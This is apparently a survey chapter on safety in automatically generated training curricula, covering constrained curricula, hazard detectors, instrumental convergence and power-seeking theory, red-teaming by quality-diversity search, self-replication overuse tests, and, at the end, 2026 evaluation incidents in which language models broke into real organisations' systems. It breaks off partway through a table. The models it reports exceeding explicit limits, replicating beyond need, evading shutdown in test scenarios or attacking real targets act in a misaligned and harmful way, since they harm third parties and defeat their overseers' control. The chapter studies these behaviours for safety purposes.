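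A limit fixes how much cost is acceptable, whatever the reward. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply limits to the choice of training tasks. Their method, safe curriculum generation (SCG), describes a task by a few numbers, $x$. In their maze, these numbers give the position of the goal and how close the agent must get to it. The agent collects a cost when it enters a hazardous area, and $V_c^{\pi}(x)$ is the average total cost of policy $\pi$ on task $x$, with later costs counting for less. Two limits apply:

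$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\varphi}\big[V_c^{\pi}(x)\big]\le D \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_c^{\pi}(x)\le \tilde D \ \text{ for every proposed } x.$$

The first limit applies to the average cost over the target tasks $\varphi$, which the agent should eventually master. The second applies to each task the curriculum proposes, because the average can be acceptable even when one task's cost is too high. Suppose both limits are 0.5 and the household robot has ten equally likely tasks, nine with no cost and one with a cost of 5. The average is exactly 0.5, which meets the first limit, but the cost of that one task is ten times the second limit.

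The maze shows why the curriculum needs its own safety rule. CURROT, which SCG builds on, gradually moves goals towards the target area at the top of the maze. Hazards lie on the direct route, so CURROT places many early goals inside them. The agent must then enter the hazard or fail the task. SCG mostly places its goals along a column without hazards, or makes them large enough for the agent to succeed from further away.

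SCG moves to fixed limits gradually. In its first phase, a task counts as safe if its cost is below the median cost of the stored successful tasks. Once that median is below $\tilde D$, SCG searches for tasks with above-median reward. In the third phase, each task must meet fixed limits on both cost and reward to count as successful. A task that counts as safe in the first phase is therefore safer than much of what the agent has done so far, but it might still be dangerous.

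Koprulu and colleagues measure violations during training by adding up the amounts by which the expected cost exceeds $D$ in each episode:

$$\text{Reg}=\sum_{l}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\varrho_l}\big[V_c^{\pi_l}(x)\big]-D\Big]_+ ,$$

where $\varrho_l$ is the mix of tasks in episode $l$, $\pi_l$ the policy at that point, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. Safe episodes therefore can't cancel dangerous ones. They report that SCG had the lowest total of all the methods they compared and learned to perform the target tasks optimally. An earlier version, Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing safety via curriculum learning*, gives maze results from ten random seeds, with five other curriculum methods and three simpler baselines. One baseline subtracts the cost from the reward when it selects tasks, much like a penalty with $\lambda=1$.

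These results come from environments that share one cost function, which people wrote in advance. A generator that writes a new program for each task would also need a cost function for each task, and if the same model writes both, it can leave the hazard out. The cost also has to include events that do no damage during practice, such as opening a child lock.

### A detector at every step

Expected cost is a poor measure for an act that should never happen, since one serious event in a thousand runs barely changes the average. SCOPE-Gen, the system in *Beyond Task Completion* that adds a hazard to an already verified task, treats a single event as decisive. It defines a set $\mathcal H$ of forbidden combinations of state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, and the full score for an attempt is

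$$r = r_c\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[(s_t,a_t)\notin\mathcal H\big].$$

Here $r_c$ measures how far the agent completed the task, from 0 to 1. The factor for each step is 1 if the step is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden, so one forbidden step reduces the score to zero. An agent that abandons a task it could have completed safely also loses points, because its $r_c$ is lower.

The detector runs at every step because the final state can look harmless. An agent might trigger a hazard and then return the screen to how it looked before. A robot that swings a hot pan over the resident's lap on its way to the table leaves the same final scene as one that walks around the resident.

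SCOPE-Gen covers deceptive pop-ups, planted text, phishing pages, stray credentials and notes with malicious instructions. Each hazard has its own detector, and two of the detectors do not quite match the paper's descriptions. The agent is supposed to ignore or close a pop-up, but the detector flags any click inside the pop-up window, so an agent that clicked a close button there would count as unsafe. The credential hazard includes both using and leaking credentials, but the detector flags only typing or submitting on the fake login page, so it would miss an agent that pasted the password into an email. Testing each detector on a few borderline cases before training should expose such gaps.

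The developers used the detectors to select training examples. From 914 tasks with an added hazard, they kept 460 attempts in which the agent recognised the risk and still completed the task safely. They trained versions of one model on different mixtures of data and tested them on OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 tasks in which harmless-looking requests can lead to harm. Training on ordinary tasks alone produced an avoidance rate of 6.7%, and adding the risk examples raised it to 13.0%. Adding 81 hand-picked refusals to that mixture raised it to 66.3%.

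The detector-approved examples therefore contributed little to this measure on their own. But the paper acknowledges that the benchmark counts every attempt that doesn't end in harm the same way, whether the agent worked around the danger, refused or failed. Testing a definition that separates safe completion from failure, as SCOPE-Gen's own score does, requires a benchmark that also distinguishes them.

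### Ratings and averages

When developers can't settle a question with a sensor or log, they often ask a language model for a rating. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5-mini to rate skill files for six risks: privacy, prompt injection, illegal or offensive content, discrimination, damage to the system and communication with untrusted parties. Each rating runs from 0 to 100, where higher means safer, and a file's safety score is the average of the six.

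Files by four automatic methods had average safety scores between 92.53 and 94.59, while files by human authors averaged 92.01. This is weak evidence that people write more dangerous skills. The human files helped an agent complete 74.5% of the tasks, compared with 31.08% for the best automatic method. A third of the human files contained scripts, while almost none of the generated files did. The human files scored lowest on system integrity, at 79.71, perhaps because a file that does more on a computer has more ways to damage it. The judge read the files without running them, so it could not observe whether a powerful script had harmful effects. Zhong and colleagues repeated some of the agent's performance tests three times but did not repeat the safety ratings.

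Averaging can also hide a very low rating in one category. A file rated 0 for system integrity and 100 for everything else would have a safety score of 83.3, which looks only slightly worse than usual.

TRUSS has the same weakness in the score it uses to describe a good skill file:

$$F-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}R_j .$$

$F$ is the improvement in task success from using the file, $R_j$ the probability that an agent using it violates property $j$, $J$ the number of properties and $\lambda$ the weight given to safety. If $J=10$ and an agent using the file always violates one property but never the others, the average risk is only 0.1. With $\lambda=1$, an increase of 11 percentage points in task success would outweigh that guaranteed violation. Zhang and colleagues divide by $J$ so that the penalty stays comparable when the number of properties changes, but this means every new property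 reduces the weight of the others. With 20 properties, the same violation would add only 0.05 to the average risk.

Other ways of combining the risks avoid this. The table compares the file that always violates one property with a file that violates each of the ten properties in 10% of runs, independently of the others.

| Measure | One certain violation | Ten violations at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
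| Average risk | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest single risk | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Share of runs with any violation | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Limit of 0.05 on each property | Fails | Fails |

The two files have the same average. The maximum reveals the certain violation but makes the second file look fairly safe, although something goes wrong in about two out of three runs. A separate limit on each property catches both, and the limits can differ. A household robot might have a limit of 0.001 for burns and 0.05 for blocking a doorway. Someone has to justify each number, and strict limits take many test runs to check. Many small risks can still add up while each stays within its limit, so it is worth also limiting the share of runs with any violation.

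TRUSS aims for an average, but its certification requires every applicable property to be resolved in the tested scenarios, so it works more like a separate limit on each property. How much this guarantees depends on the scenarios. On 187 tasks from one benchmark, the generated files passed all the safety probes. On 155 cases from another, which tested whether TRUSS could repair vulnerable files, attacks still succeeded in 19.35% of cases with GPT-5.5, down from 38.71%, and in 29.68% with GPT-5.4, down from 46.45%.

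### When a hazard becomes an axis of the search

A hazard can also enter the generator as a **descriptor**, a measured feature that the generator uses to sort tasks or behaviours and identify new ones. Descriptors are central to quality-diversity search, which looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. In a common version, the descriptors form a grid, and the search keeps the best solution found for each cell. It progresses by filling empty cells or finding better solutions for filled ones.

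Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) applied this to attacks on language models in *Rainbow Teaming*. One axis of their grid is the type of risk, such as fraud, and the other is the style of attack, such as role play. The system takes a stored prompt, has a language model rewrite it for another cell, and sends the result to the model under test. A judge model compares the response with the one the cell's current prompt produced, and the system keeps the more effective prompt in that cell. The developers want to fill every cell because the finished collection shows where the model is weak and provides examples for safety training.

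The same grid would be dangerous in a curriculum. Suppose a developer wants to track burn risk and gives the household robot's generator a descriptor for the closest distance between a hot pan and the resident, with cells for more than a metre, 50 to 100 cm, 25 to 50 cm and less than 25 cm. The last cell starts empty, so a task that brings the pan within 25 cm counts as new, and the search favours it even though the developer added the descriptor to avoid burns.

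One remedy is to take the hazard out of the grid and make it a constraint. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) does this in URSA, a quality-diversity method for learning skills on physical robots. For each skill $z$, the robot solves

$$\max V(s,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert(1-\gamma)\psi(s,z)-z\rVert_2\le\delta \ \text{ and } \ C(s,z)\le 0 .$$

$V$ is the expected reward from state $s$. The first condition keeps the measured features of the behaviour, averaged over time with a discount $\gamma$, within a distance $\delta$ of the requested skill. $C$ is the expected future cost of unsafe events such as falling. The robot can look for variety in any feature, but it gains nothing from finding new ways to fall. If costs are never negative, the limit of zero allows no expected violations, but if safe steps had negative costs, steady walking could offset a fall.

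Removing the named hazard from the descriptors may not be enough, because other descriptors can lead to it. A generator that varies hand speed will eventually produce very fast movements, some of which will be dangerous near a person. Developers can check for this by logging the hazard separately and seeing which cells it occurs in. If they want examples of every level of burn risk, they can collect them in a separate test archive that never supplies training tasks.

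### One hazard written three ways

The hot-pan hazard can take three forms, depending on where in the loop the developers apply it.

- **As a descriptor**, it is the shortest distance between the resident and a pan above 60 °C during a run. Any value under 50 cm counts as unsafe.
- **As a classifier question**, it goes to a language model that reads the task before training: "Could a robot that earns full reward on this task bring a pan hotter than 60 °C within 50 cm of a person? Answer yes, no or cannot tell."
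- **As a task label**, it is the judgement of a person who reads the task, watches a recording of the trained robot and decides whether the task teaches the robot to expose people to burns.

The three would agree on most tasks. In the following invented cases they do not.

| Task | Descriptor | Classifier question | Task label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a hot pan of soup on the table beside the seated resident | Unsafe (30 cm) | Yes | Safe: a normal way to serve a meal |
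| Carry a cold pan closely past the resident | Safe (the pan is cold) | No | Unsafe: the robot may do the same with a hot pan |
| Fill a cup in the resident's hand from a boiling kettle | Safe (no pan) | No | Unsafe: the water could scald the resident |
| Take a hot pan to the sink, when the resident unexpectedly steps in front of the robot | Unsafe (20 cm) | No | Safe: the robot stopped at once |

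Each disagreement involves a different part of the rule. The soup case needs a decision about the threshold, or an exception for a pan standing on a table. In the kettle case, "a pan" was too narrow, and "anything above 60 °C" would be better. In the last case, the descriptor recorded a distance but not whether the robot or the resident was moving, so the log should include that too.

The cold pan case is different because rewording would not help. The descriptor and the question are correct about this task, but the person is predicting what the robot would do with a hot pan. Only a test with a hot pan can show whether that prediction is right.

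### Checking that people agree

Developers will often use human labels to decide which of the other two forms is wrong. This works only if different people give the same label, so at least two people should label the same tasks independently before discussing any.

The share of tasks on which they agree can be misleading when most tasks are safe. Suppose two people label 200 tasks. Both call 180 safe and 6 unsafe, and each calls 7 tasks unsafe that the other calls safe. They agree on 186 of 200 tasks, or 93%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

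$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each person had handed out the same number of labels at random. Here each person labels 6.5% of the tasks unsafe, so $p_e = 0.065^2+0.935^2\approx 0.878$ and $\kappa\approx 0.42$. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance. The counts show the problem even more plainly, since the two people agreed on only 6 of the 20 tasks that either of them called unsafe. The 72.7% agreement between people and OMNI-EPIC's success detector is also a raw figure, so it says little about how much of the agreement was due to chance.

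Kappa depends on how common unsafe tasks are in the sample, so values from different samples are hard to compare. Developers should also report the counts, and include enough suspicious and borderline tasks to test the rule on the cases where it matters. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can handle more than two labellers and missing labels.

When the value is low, developers can find out what the labellers disagree about by asking them about each part of the rule separately: whether the object was hot enough, how close it came, whether the robot caused the approach, and whether the result was acceptable. If their answers differ on the first three, the instructions or the recordings need work, and the developers should test the new version on fresh tasks, because the labellers will remember the old ones. If the labellers agree on the temperature and the distance but still disagree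 about whether the result was acceptable, clearer wording will not settle it, because they differ on how much risk is acceptable at a dinner table. The developers then have to choose a limit and write it into the rule.

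## Instrumental skills as hazard categories

The hot-pan rule names an object, a temperature and a distance, but some dangerous skills aren't tied to a particular object. A household robot might learn to collect spare batteries, keep a second route to the kitchen open, avoid being switched off or mislead the resident about its work. It could use any of these skills while cooking, cleaning or fetching medicine. They are **instrumental skills**, meaning they help with almost any goal, so a hazard list sorted by subject has no obvious place for them.

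An automatic curriculum may be especially likely to teach instrumental skills. Generators propose tasks that build on what the system has already learned, and a skill that helps with almost any goal will make many later tasks learnable. For example, a robot that can find batteries can attempt more of the tasks the generator proposes next than one that can fold a napkin. This argument is inferred from how the training loops work rather than from measurements.

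### From "drives" to instrumental convergence

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, even if their goals were harmless. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they would be present unless designers counteracted them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the thesis of **instrumental convergence**, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent whose goal lies in the future has a reason to survive to work on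 it, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Misleading people can serve all five aims, though it is not one of them, and later benchmarks test for it directly.

Bostrom also describes conditions under which these reasons weaken. An agent that cannot easily get resources, or turn them into something useful, may do better to use what it already has to pursue its goal. For example, a robot with a ten-minute kitchen job has little reason to look for spare batteries, because the search would take longer than the job.

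### The POWER formula and a fork in the corridor

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of this idea an exact form. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and represent each goal by a reward function $R$, which assigns a reward to every state of the environment. The POWER of a state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

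POWER is how well the agent could do from $s$ onwards, averaged over the goals it might have, which are represented by reward functions $R$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$. For each reward function, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from $s$ onwards, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

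Suppose the household robot stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to one room and the right corridor to a choice of three, all equally far away, and the robot stays permanently in the room it enters. Only the rooms carry rewards, and each room's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four rooms is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that the best policy is to go right is three in four.

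If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a single draw averages 0.5 and the best of three averages 0.75. The robot's POWER is therefore 0.5 after it turns left and 0.75 after it turns right. The probability of going right is also 0.75, but this is a coincidence. With two rooms on the left, the probability that the best policy goes right would be 0.6, while POWER would be about 0.67 on the left and still 0.75 on the right.

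Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that does not require independent rewards. It applies when one branch contains a relabelled copy of everything the other branch offers and the agent can reach each branch only by choosing it at the fork. For any initial assignment of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is a very small branch because it is a state with no exits, and in many environments most reward functions favour avoiding it. The same reasoning favours avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man, so this notion of seeking power includes ordinary competent play.

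The theorem concerns optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent, and trained policies are rarely optimal. The option with more POWER also isn't always the better choice. In one of the paper's examples, the option with more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is best for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

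*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality. In the paper, a way of making decisions is **retargetable** if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose every setting that sends the robot left has $n$ rearrangements that send it right, and no two of these rearrangements coincide. Then at least $n$ times as many settings send it right as left. At the fork, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the rooms. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18, so $n$ is 3. The result does not apply to a robot that goes left whatever its settings, because that robot is not retargetable. But developers want a learner that follows whatever reward they give it, and such a learner is retargetable.

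Both results count all rearrangements of the rewards equally, but a generator instructed to write sensible household tasks will favour some rearrangements over others. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that a reward function need not describe the goals of the agent trained on it. The theorems therefore help explain why so many tasks reward keeping options open, but they do not predict what a particular robot will do.

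### What a broad ban would remove

A rule against acquiring resources would reject the task of collecting flour and eggs for a cake. It would also remove most strategy games and many planning tasks, which often consist of getting the right things in the right order. A rule against avoiding interruption would stop a robot from learning not to fall down the stairs, since a fall ends its work. A rule against misleading others would exclude poker and hide-and-seek.

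A ban on preserving options would even penalise careful behaviour. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room containing a vase. Optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because breaking it leaves the robot with fewer options.

POWER does not separate acceptable from dangerous behaviour either. A robot has more POWER when its battery is charged than when it is flat, and more in a tidy room than when it is boxed in by chairs. To set a maximum level of POWER, developers would have to choose which goals to average over and find the best policy for each, which is impractical in a realistic home.

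### Four narrower criteria

In all these examples, the skill becomes objectionable because of how the robot uses it. A narrower rule could flag a behaviour only if the robot takes more than the task needs, acts at another party's expense, violates an explicit limit, or continues after reaching the goal. The invented cases below test these criteria.

| What the robot does | More than needed | At another's expense | Against a limit | After the goal |
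|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges its battery before a long cleaning job | No | No | No | No |
| Takes ten unused batteries for a torch that needs two | Yes | No | No | No |
| Takes the one battery it needs from the resident's hearing aid | No | Yes | No | No |
| Charges at a socket the resident has told it not to use | No | No | Yes | No |
| Keeps a spare trolley in reserve after serving dinner | No | No | No | Yes |
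| Reports that the floor is clean when it is not | No | Unclear | No | No |

Measuring **excess over need** requires a figure for the need. One option is to define $N_\tau$ as the smallest amount with which a reference robot completes task $\tau$ in, say, 95% of runs. If the learner takes an amount $u$, its excess is $u-N_\tau$, and the rule can allow a small margin for reserves, such as a spare battery. The calculation fails for a task like "collect as much wood as possible", where every extra log earns reward and therefore counts as needed. Developers can spot such rewards in the code before training and cap them.

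*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to open chests with keys in a simple game. The agent learned to pursue the keys as well as the chests, and in environments with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. The number of chests is a natural value for $N_\tau$, so counting the keys the agent collected would have exposed the excess.

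**Expense to another party** is harder to measure, because it requires comparing what that party has with what it would otherwise have had. Every win at chess is a loss for the opponent, so the rule needs an exception for losses within a game that the other player chose to join. The environment must also contain somebody who can lose something, since emptying the medicine cupboard in an unoccupied simulated flat takes nothing from anyone. Turner and colleagues mention earlier experiments with a two-player game, in which agents that minimised a human's control over the future behaved like adversaries, while agents that maximised it were helpful. A test could therefore record how many of the resident's usual activities are still possible after the robot has finished.

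**Explicit limits** are the easiest to check, but they cover only what somebody thought to forbid. Developers can set one permanent limit by stating that a stop command always applies. A robot that moves its off switch out of the resident's reach so it can finish the washing-up would break that limit, even if it takes nothing and harms nobody.

**Persistence after the goal** appears in Bostrom's example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so doesn't sacrifice anything it values. Developers would miss this behavior if a training attempt ended as soon as the robot succeeded. They would have to let the simulation run for a few more minutes and log whether the robot gives back the resources it took.

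Most of the rules in the table wouldn't catch the false report about the floor. Misleading somebody doesn't involve an amount, so it needs its own rule. For example, the rule could compare everything the robot reports about its work with the simulator's log, except in games that allow bluffing.

These criteria give developers good reason to reject tasks that reward excess and to record the trained robot's propensities. But a robot that can take two batteries can usually take ten, so developers also have to record the capability.

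### From MACHIAVELLI to tests of language models

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early attempt to put numbers on such categories. An agent plays text adventures by choosing actions from a menu, and annotations on each scene record what its choices lead to. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), which builds on the benchmark, gives its power score as

$$\text{Power}(\pi)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(E_{\text{watts}}+E_{\text{money}}+E_{\text{wellbeing}}+E_{\text{influence}}\big).$$

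Each $E$ is the total of one kind of power over a whole game, and the score is the average over $k$ games played with policy $\pi$. The benchmark scores harm to others and thirteen kinds of ethical violation separately, so developers can distinguish an agent that earns money from one that steals it. But the power score includes all the power an agent gains, even what the game required.

According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), game-playing agents that Pan and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails were the best at reaching their goals and had the highest rate of unethical behaviour. GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between reaching goals and behaving ethically. A curriculum generator that rewards only success in such games would therefore favour the agents that behave worst.

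InstrumentalEval, which He and colleagues published in 2025, tests language models with 76 written scenarios. The scenarios cover shutdown evasion, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The benchmark has no category for resource acquisition on its own, which is the broadest category. A second language model rates each response.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) applied these scenarios to 16 stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model. The share of responses that showed instrumental reasoning was 25.0% after training on example answers and 38.2% after training on preferences. It then peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and fell to 11.8% in the final model. In a larger model from the same family, the share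 fell from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% at the end, but the researchers did not test the stages in between.

The fall suggests that reinforcement learning does not always strengthen such behaviour. One explanation from Alparslan and colleagues is that a mathematics or coding problem gives a model little direct reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. If so, the result may not hold for generated tasks in which an agent must manage supplies over a long period.

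The measurements are also rough. Two judge models agreed on 68.75% of responses on average and 55.26% at the peak. The lower figure is little better than chance, because one judge applied the label to almost half the responses. The abstract and the main text give different p-values for the final fall, although all are below 0.05. The scenarios test what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do with real tools.

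### Self-replication and the excess criterion

Self-replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself, is an instrumental skill that researchers have studied in more detail. Many older tests measured only whether a model could do it. More recent work separates the abilities and decisions involved.

*SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) uses one scale for a model's ability to make a running copy of itself and another for whether replication persists and works in different computing environments. The tested models still faced significant obstacles to persistent replication, including trouble retaining context. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides replication into four milestones: noticing a need, deciding to make a copy, producing one that works, and confirming that it solved the problem.

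Such a division helps with a curriculum because most of the component abilities are part of ordinary computer administration, and banning each one would remove a lot of useful work. Developers can instead list the abilities as one dangerous set, as with the two smoke-alarm skills, and test for the combination.

Zhang and colleagues also turned excess over need into a number. They gave 21 models the job of keeping a simulated online service running under heavy demand, which an agent could do by adding copies of itself. The instructions did not mention copying. The Overuse Rate is the share of $T$ runs in which the agent made more copies than the job required:

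$$\text{OR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\{n_t>N_{\text{req}}\},$$

where $n_t$ is the number of copies in run $t$ and $N_{\text{req}}$ the number required. Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both made copies in all ten of their runs, but Qwen made too many every time and Claude never did. A test of capability alone would have rated them the same.

The researchers then repeated the test with an instruction not to use the system's resources. The results for four models show that the criteria can lead to different conclusions.

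| Model | Made copies, normal | Overuse, normal | Made copies, forbidden | Overuse, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 100% | 100% | 90% | 70% |

Claude Sonnet 4 passed every run when judged by the excess criterion, but when judged by explicit limits, it failed every run in which the limit applied. As worded in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports a similar test, the limit was that agents were "not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources". This deliberately conflicted with the job, so an agent could not both obey the limit and restore the service. A rule based on limits should therefore state that the limit takes priority over the goal.

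The overuse rate also doesn't show how large the excess was. GPT-4o made more copies than it needed in only one of ten runs, but it made 38 copies in total. If two copies per run were enough, as other models' results suggest, that one run must have produced at least 20. Developers should record the amount of overuse as well as its frequency. Ten runs is also a small sample, so a model that showed no overuse could still have a true rate of about one in four.

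### The case against these categories

Thorstad argues that the thesis of instrumental convergence conflates several claims of different strength. Power could be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, and agents could pursue it without going far enough to disempower humanity. Money is useful for many of his own goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also questions the thesis, arguing that agents with different goals may pursue different means.

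These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as forecasts, but a hazard category for skills depends only on the weakest of Thorstad's claims. If a skill is useful for many tasks, a generator is likely to produce tasks that teach it, whatever goals the learner later has. Whether the learner then uses the skill harmfully depends on its propensities. Thorstad's bank example also supports the narrower criteria, because earning wages and robbing a bank both bring in money but differ in who bears the cost.

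One of Thorstad's objections applies directly to POWER as a measurement. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour entering it. Yet its states might differ only slightly, like different ways of counting sheep, and a sensible agent might consider them no better than being switched off.

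The same problem could occur in a household simulator. If the program stores a thousand positions for a sock in the laundry room but only "open" and "closed" for the front door, counting states will make the laundry room appear to offer far more options. To measure options, developers should count outcomes that matter to somebody, such as which rooms the resident can enter, and they have to choose those outcomes themselves.

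Other critics think these categories attribute human motives to machines. Bostrom replies that the argument doesn't require a machine to have an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns because not filing would interfere with their other plans, and nobody would call this a drive. The agent that hoarded keys was a simple game-playing program, so greed isn't needed to explain its behaviour.

Thorstad grants that trained systems can pick up wrong goals, but doubts that language models would do so as crudely as the agent that collected keys and ignored chests. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would behave that way, it said no. Zhang and colleagues instead recorded what models did, and found that some made unnecessary copies in none of their runs and others in all of them. That range counts against a drive common to all models, but also against the idea that people merely imagine such behaviour.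 Making a few unnecessary copies is still very far from disempowering humanity, but a household robot can do harm on a much smaller scale, for instance by taking the battery out of a hearing aid.

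## When a skill is harmless in simulation and dangerous in use

A skill can be harmless in the simulation where an agent learns it and dangerous where someone later uses it. An agent that learns to fight in a video game hurts nobody, because its opponents are programs. Breaking into a mock server exposes only invented data, and the other side loses only a few points to a bluff in a negotiation exercise. In other settings, the same abilities could injure a person, expose a hospital's records or cheat a customer. Simply labelling the skill "safe" or "unsafe" will be wrong in one of the two settings, so the label has to name the setting it applies to.

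### Transfer, access and recognition

Whether a skill practised in simulation becomes dangerous depends on whether it transfers to deployment, which tools and access the deployed system has, and whether the learner can tell simulation from deployment.

How well a skill transfers from simulation to real use depends on how much the two have in common. An agent that presses buttons to make a game character fight learns nothing about moving a real arm. But a practice negotiation and a real one both consist of written messages, and a mock server may run the same software as a real one. Skills with text and software should therefore transfer more readily than physical skills, although this conclusion rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

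Access covers everything the deployed system can reach, such as the rooms a robot may enter or the passwords, payment methods and internet connection that a software agent can use. A model that can break into servers is much less dangerous on a computer with no network connection.

Developers may want the learner to behave differently in the two settings, for example to bluff in the exercise but be honest with customers. The learner then has to be able to tell which setting it is in.

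For a single occasion, the three parts combine into a probability of harm:

$$h = a\,u\,t .$$

Here $a$ is the probability that the system has the access it needs, $u$ the probability that it then uses the skill where it should not, and $t$ the probability that the attempt works well enough to do harm. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the formula doesn't require them to be independent. Recognition enters through $u$:

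$$u = c\,v_{\text{real}} + (1-c)\,v_{\text{sim}},$$

where $c$ is the probability that the learner recognises a real setting as real, $v_{\text{real}}$ the probability that it goes ahead anyway, and $v_{\text{sim}}$ the probability that it goes ahead when it takes the setting for a simulation. Better recognition reduces the danger only if $v_{\text{real}}$ is lower than $v_{\text{sim}}$.

### A label with two settings

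Wei and colleagues give "use the toaster to heat the mug" as an example of a new task that FATE, their task generator for robots, should discover. This is harmless in a simulator that doesn't model electrical faults or fire, but in a real kitchen the toaster could overheat or the drink could spill into it. A label for the household robot might look like this, with invented values.

| Entry | Value |
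|---|---|
| Skill | Warm a mug by standing it on a running toaster |
| Training world | A simulated kitchen without electrical faults or fire; the prompt allows any appliance |
| Intended deployment | A home with a working toaster, where the resident is often asleep |
| Transfer | In a more accurate simulator, 30% of attempts overheat the toaster or spill into it |
| Access | The robot can reach the toaster and switch it on whenever it makes tea |
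| Recognition | None: the robot acts on camera images and behaves the same in both kitchens |
| Result | Unsafe in this deployment |

Suppose the robot makes tea five times a day and tries the toaster 2% of the time. Then $h = 1 \times 0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.006$ per cup, or about 11 dangerous events a year. If the toaster has power on only 5% of these occasions, because the resident controls the plug, the figure falls to about one event every two years.

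Because $u$ is a propensity, developers can set it to 1 to label the capability alone. The probability of harm is then 0.3 with free access to the toaster and 0.015 with the controlled plug. With a limit of 0.02, developers would reject the skill in the first case and allow it in the second, and the label would have to list the plug as a condition.

FATE's feasibility check can't replace this label, because a dangerous skill that passes is one the system can learn. Wei and colleagues also include a repair step that changes the scene, the reward or the control settings when a task fails. If the mug were too wide for the toaster, this step could resize the mug and make a dangerous skill learnable.

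### What happened in the 2026 cyber evaluations

The most detailed evidence on recognition comes from tests in which language models attacked real organisations during what should have been exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice machine. The models were told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

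The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and continued each time.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation and released harmful software, which 15 outside systems ran.
- An internal research model treated its targets as part of the exercise for most of the run, but stopped when it recognised a real company.

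In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and thought that more advanced models might be responding better. In September, Anthropic corrected this account in a reassessment. It added a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic also acknowledged that its July report had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The internal model's decision to stop now looks partly like luck, because when the researchers re-ran it from that point, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of attempts.

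The reassessment also includes experiments that distinguish between recognising a real target and stopping. The researchers edited the record of a run, let the model continue from there, and checked whether it went ahead.

| Model | Change to the record | Went ahead without the change | Went ahead with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Business registration showing that the company is real | 69% | 67% |
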